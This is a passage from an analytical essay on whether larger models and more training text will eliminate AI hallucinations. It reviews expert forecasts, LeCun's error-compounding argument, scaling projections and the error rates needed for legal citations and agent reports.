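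Others made bolder predictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, says that LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months. By Marcus's account in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. In April 2024, a former Google researcher made a one-year forecast, reported in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). That forecast would be difficult to prove wrong, because "solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved".

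Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is often listed with these optimists, but the statement people usually cite, from May 2025, was about current models. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways, and said that it depends on how one measures it. The article also mentions internal tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes. Dataconomy's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025) adds that Amodei did not regard hallucination as a necessary barrier to human-level AI. The comparison with people is still open, because none of the tests of rare facts described above had people answer the same questions from memory, and most people asked when Eliot, Maine, was founded would say that they don't know.

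Researchers as a group were less hopeful than company heads. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of them for a report by 24 experts (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). About 60% doubted that problems with factuality or trustworthiness would be solved soon, according to an article reposted by Times of Ahmedabad (2025).

### Forecasts that it never would

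Sceptics have done better, partly because "it will still be a problem" is an easier forecast to get right. At the start of 2025, in *Review of past predictions*, Marcus predicted with high confidence that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI" that year, and they did. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of 17 such predictions as correct and noted that GPT-5 had not solved hallucinations. But the forecast didn't specify an error rate, so a rate of 2% on hard questions would have confirmed it as well as one of 49%. Scores on AA-Omniscience moved across most of that range within about a year of the first results.

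Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". It is not yet clear whether she is right. She also predicted that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. That prediction has held up better than any other here, and Li's tiers show almost exactly the pattern she described.

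Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a mathematical argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. LeCun's slides for a seminar in New York called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Demin, in *Objective-Driven AI*, notes the same argument from a talk in 2023, with the conclusion that models of this kind can't be made factual.

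Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is right. With a per-token error rate e of 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1%, about every 700. But the assumption that every error is permanent is doubtful. A model that reasons before answering can write down a wrong answer, detect the mistake and correct it. Commenters raised this objection in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. Miranda suggests testing whether a process with some chance of recovery fits real systems better, especially when a program checks each step.

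The argument also assumes e is the same for every token. In a sentence about a small museum, most tokens are grammar, which models almost never get wrong, and nearly all the risk of error is in the few that give the year. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor guide to how fast models will learn rare facts. It is more useful when each unit is a factual claim rather than a token.

### Forecasts still open

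Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has run two markets on whether hallucinations will be "a fixed problem". The one for the end of 2025 stood at 8% that November. The other, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, stood at 40% in February 2026.

The second market covers whole products, including any search tool, and its creator was inclined to accept a reduction of 95% or more as a fix. One trader instead proposed requiring fewer than about 3% wrong answers on SimpleQA, with more than half of the questions attempted. Gemini 4 Argon has since come close to that on AA-Omniscience, without search, by attempting about half of the questions and getting about 2% wrong. A user who wanted the other half answered might not consider the problem fixed. The 40% therefore reflects uncertainty about what counts as a fix as well as about the technology.

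In August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which would presumably include getting facts right. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, doubts this prediction and says that people are still better at not making things up.

### Three cases for size and text

BLOOM, the open model that Kandpal and colleagues tested in 2022, has 176 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion, about nine times as many. Another five years at that pace would multiply the number by a further 16. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, so the table also includes a much lower figure and a much higher one. The table's figures for text are also assumptions, and they count repeated passes over the same text. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times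 the number of tokens. The last column assumes that models keep using the same share of their parameters for each token.

| Case for about 2031 | Total parameters | Training text | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 times (5 trillion) | no increase | 3 times |
| Middle | 15 times (24 trillion) | 3 times | 45 times |
| High | 100 times (160 trillion) | 10 times | 1,000 times |

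The next table applies the quantization model's exponents to these cases. Each cell gives the reduction in the unlearned share of use, first for α = 0.083 and then for α = 0.24.

| Case | If parameters are the limit | If text is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% / 23% | none |
| Middle | 20% / 48% | 8% / 19% |
| High | 32% / 67% | 16% / 36% |

If a model today lacks the fact it needs for 10% of the questions people ask, a model in the early 2030s would, in the middle case, still lack it for 5–8% if parameters are the limit, or 8–9% if text is the limit. Even in the high case, the figure would be at least 3%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because people's questions lean further towards rare facts than text does.

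The largest models are probably limited more by exposures than by storage, so the text column is more relevant to them. But larger models also learn more from each exposure, so the answer is likely between the two columns.

The frontier moves much further than these percentages suggest. At the rate that Gu and colleagues measured, a model with 15 times the parameters learns facts about 22 times rarer, and one with 100 times the parameters learns facts about 200 times rarer. If the amount of training text is the limit, models learn facts only three times rarer in the middle case and ten times rarer in the high one. A fact that appears ten times in today's training text would appear 100 times in the high case, which was enough for models to learn many facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

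The open models that set Li's first five tiers grow about sevenfold in size from one tier to the next, so 15 times the parameters would raise a model by between one and two tiers. GPT-5.5's frontier already lies between tiers 6 and 7, so in the middle case a successor could plausibly answer most questions like the one about Tadekho Hill. This is a guess, because no model sets the upper edge of tier 7 and some of its questions may be far harder than others. By then, a benchmark maker would also have found new questions that the best models fail.

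### The 50-trillion estimate

V4 Pro scores 0.43 for the quality of its references on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 published works. Smith and colleagues estimate from their fitted formula that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as V4 Pro has, to reach 0.90.

Anyone can repeat the calculation. A quality of 0.90 corresponds to a sum inside the brackets of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. With P in billions, the formula then requires

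1.48 × log10 P = 2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46 × log10 32 = 6.69

so log10 P is 4.52 and P is about 33,000 billion, or 33 trillion. Rounding doesn't explain the difference from 50 trillion, since the unrounded coefficients could only give a figure between about 32 and 35 trillion. The paper doesn't show the working behind its number, so the source of the gap is unclear.

The gap matters less than it seems, because neither figure is precise. The published standard error for the size coefficient is 0.09, which is probably too low. Changing that coefficient alone by 0.09 in either direction gives anything from 18 to 66 trillion.

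The answer depends even more on where the calculation starts and what counts as correct. The formula predicts a score of 0.56 on the rural topic for a model of V4 Pro's size, but V4 Pro scored 0.43. Starting from the actual score and using the formula only for the rate of improvement gives about 76 trillion parameters. If the model only has to name a real paper's title 90% of the time, the coefficients for that measure give about 4 trillion, less than three times V4 Pro's size.

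The same formula gives these qualities for the three cases.

| Works on the topic | 1.6 trillion parameters | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32, starting from V4 Pro's actual score | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

These are large gains. In the middle case, a model would do about as well on the rural topic as V4 Pro does today on much broader ones. Raising the rural topic from 0.90 to 0.99, however, would take a further 42-fold increase in parameters, to about 1,400 trillion.

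Near the top of the formula's curve, increasing the parameters tenfold divides the remaining error by about 4.4. In the quantization model with an α of 0.24, the same increase divides the unlearned share by only 1.7. The formula describes a fixed topic that a model eventually masters as it grows, while the quantization model describes an endless list of facts, and people's questions fall somewhere between the two.

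### What could break the projection

The formula was fitted to models with at most 405 billion parameters. The middle case is about 60 times larger than that, and the high case about 400 times. The data mostly cover the lower and middle parts of the S-shaped curve, so they are weak evidence about its top, and it is only an assumption that quality can approach 1. The scores of leading closed models give some reason to doubt it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.76, although the two may just be similar in size.

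Size also predicts scores less well than a single trend line suggests. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.75, while Kimi K2, with 1 trillion, scored 0.57. A lab that chose its training text badly could lose much of the gain projected in the middle case.

The cost of running a model may hold size down. V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than BLOOM did in 2022, so the ninefold growth in total size came with less computation per token. Using only some of the parameters for each token may continue to limit computation, but every parameter still has to be in memory. At 8 bits each, 24 trillion parameters fill 24 terabytes. A company serving hundreds of millions of people would need many copies, and might prefer a smaller model that searches for facts. If most labs make that choice, we would expect the low case.

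Good new text may also run out, in which case repeated passes over existing text can replace some of it. Ten passes turn ten statements of a fact into 100 exposures, which takes as much compute as reading ten times as much new text. But repetition adds no new facts, and if Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold is real, repetition won't help models learn the rarest facts either, because the interval between exposures stays the same.

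By contrast, the middle case could be too pessimistic for collections that a lab chooses to rewrite, such as case law or medical guidelines. Rewriting them would leave recall of other rare facts unchanged.

The projection also depends heavily on α, and the two estimates by Michaud and colleagues are too rough to settle its value.

### How rare do errors have to be?

Whether any of this is far enough depends on the use. For n independent claims, LeCun's formula gives the error rate per claim, e, at which a share s of all documents contains no errors:

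e = 1 − s^(1/n)

The table applies it to three uses. The standards are judgements, and a reader who disagrees can put in other values.

| Use | Claims | Standard | Error rate per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 1 | 99% of answers not false | 1% |
| Legal or medical citation | 20 | 99% of documents free of errors | 0.05% |
| An agent's report | 300 | half of reports free of errors | 0.23% |

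Argon's wrong-answer share on AA-Omniscience was 2%, the lowest among the leading models described above. Reaching the three rates from there means cutting errors by a factor of 2 for everyday questions, 9 for the agent and 40 for citations. If a model's hallucination rate stayed the same and only its knowledge grew, then with an α of 0.24 these reductions would take about 18 times, 9,500 times and almost 5 million times as many parameters, respectively. On a fixed topic, near the top of Smith and colleagues' curve, they would take about 3, 30 and 310 times as many.

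In the middle case, scaling would therefore be enough, or nearly enough, for everyday questions. These are also easier than the benchmark questions, and a cautious model may already meet the 1% standard on them, though nobody has measured this on a representative sample. At that rate, someone who asks ten factual questions a day would get a false answer about once every ten days. That seems tolerable for trivia and travel plans, provided the model doesn't reach 1% by declining half the questions, as Argon did on the benchmark.

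Legal citations require much higher accuracy, because a single invented case can discredit a whole filing. Human checking relaxes this requirement. If a lawyer catches nine in ten errors, the model can have an error rate of 0.5% instead of 0.05%. But people miss some errors. In May 2025, a lawyer for Anthropic admitted that a manual check had missed an incorrect citation, produced by Claude, in an expert report for a copyright case (Fortune, 2025).

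One case can't show how common such errors are. Even a full count of court filings known to contain invented citations would be hard to convert into an error rate. The count could rise because more lawyers use AI, even if AI citations became more reliable, and it would miss errors that nobody noticed.

If an agent gets 2% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, only about one in 400 reports containing 300 claims each would be free of errors. In practice errors tend to cluster, because an agent that confuses two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once, so the share of error-free reports would be somewhat higher. A mistake can also lead to others if the agent bases later steps on it.

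The chance of recovery that Miranda describes makes the most difference here. If the agent checks every claim against a source and catches nine in ten of its errors, the error rate per claim falls to 0.2% and about 55% of its reports would have no errors. Getting the same tenfold reduction from size alone would take about 15,000 times as many parameters at an α of 0.24.
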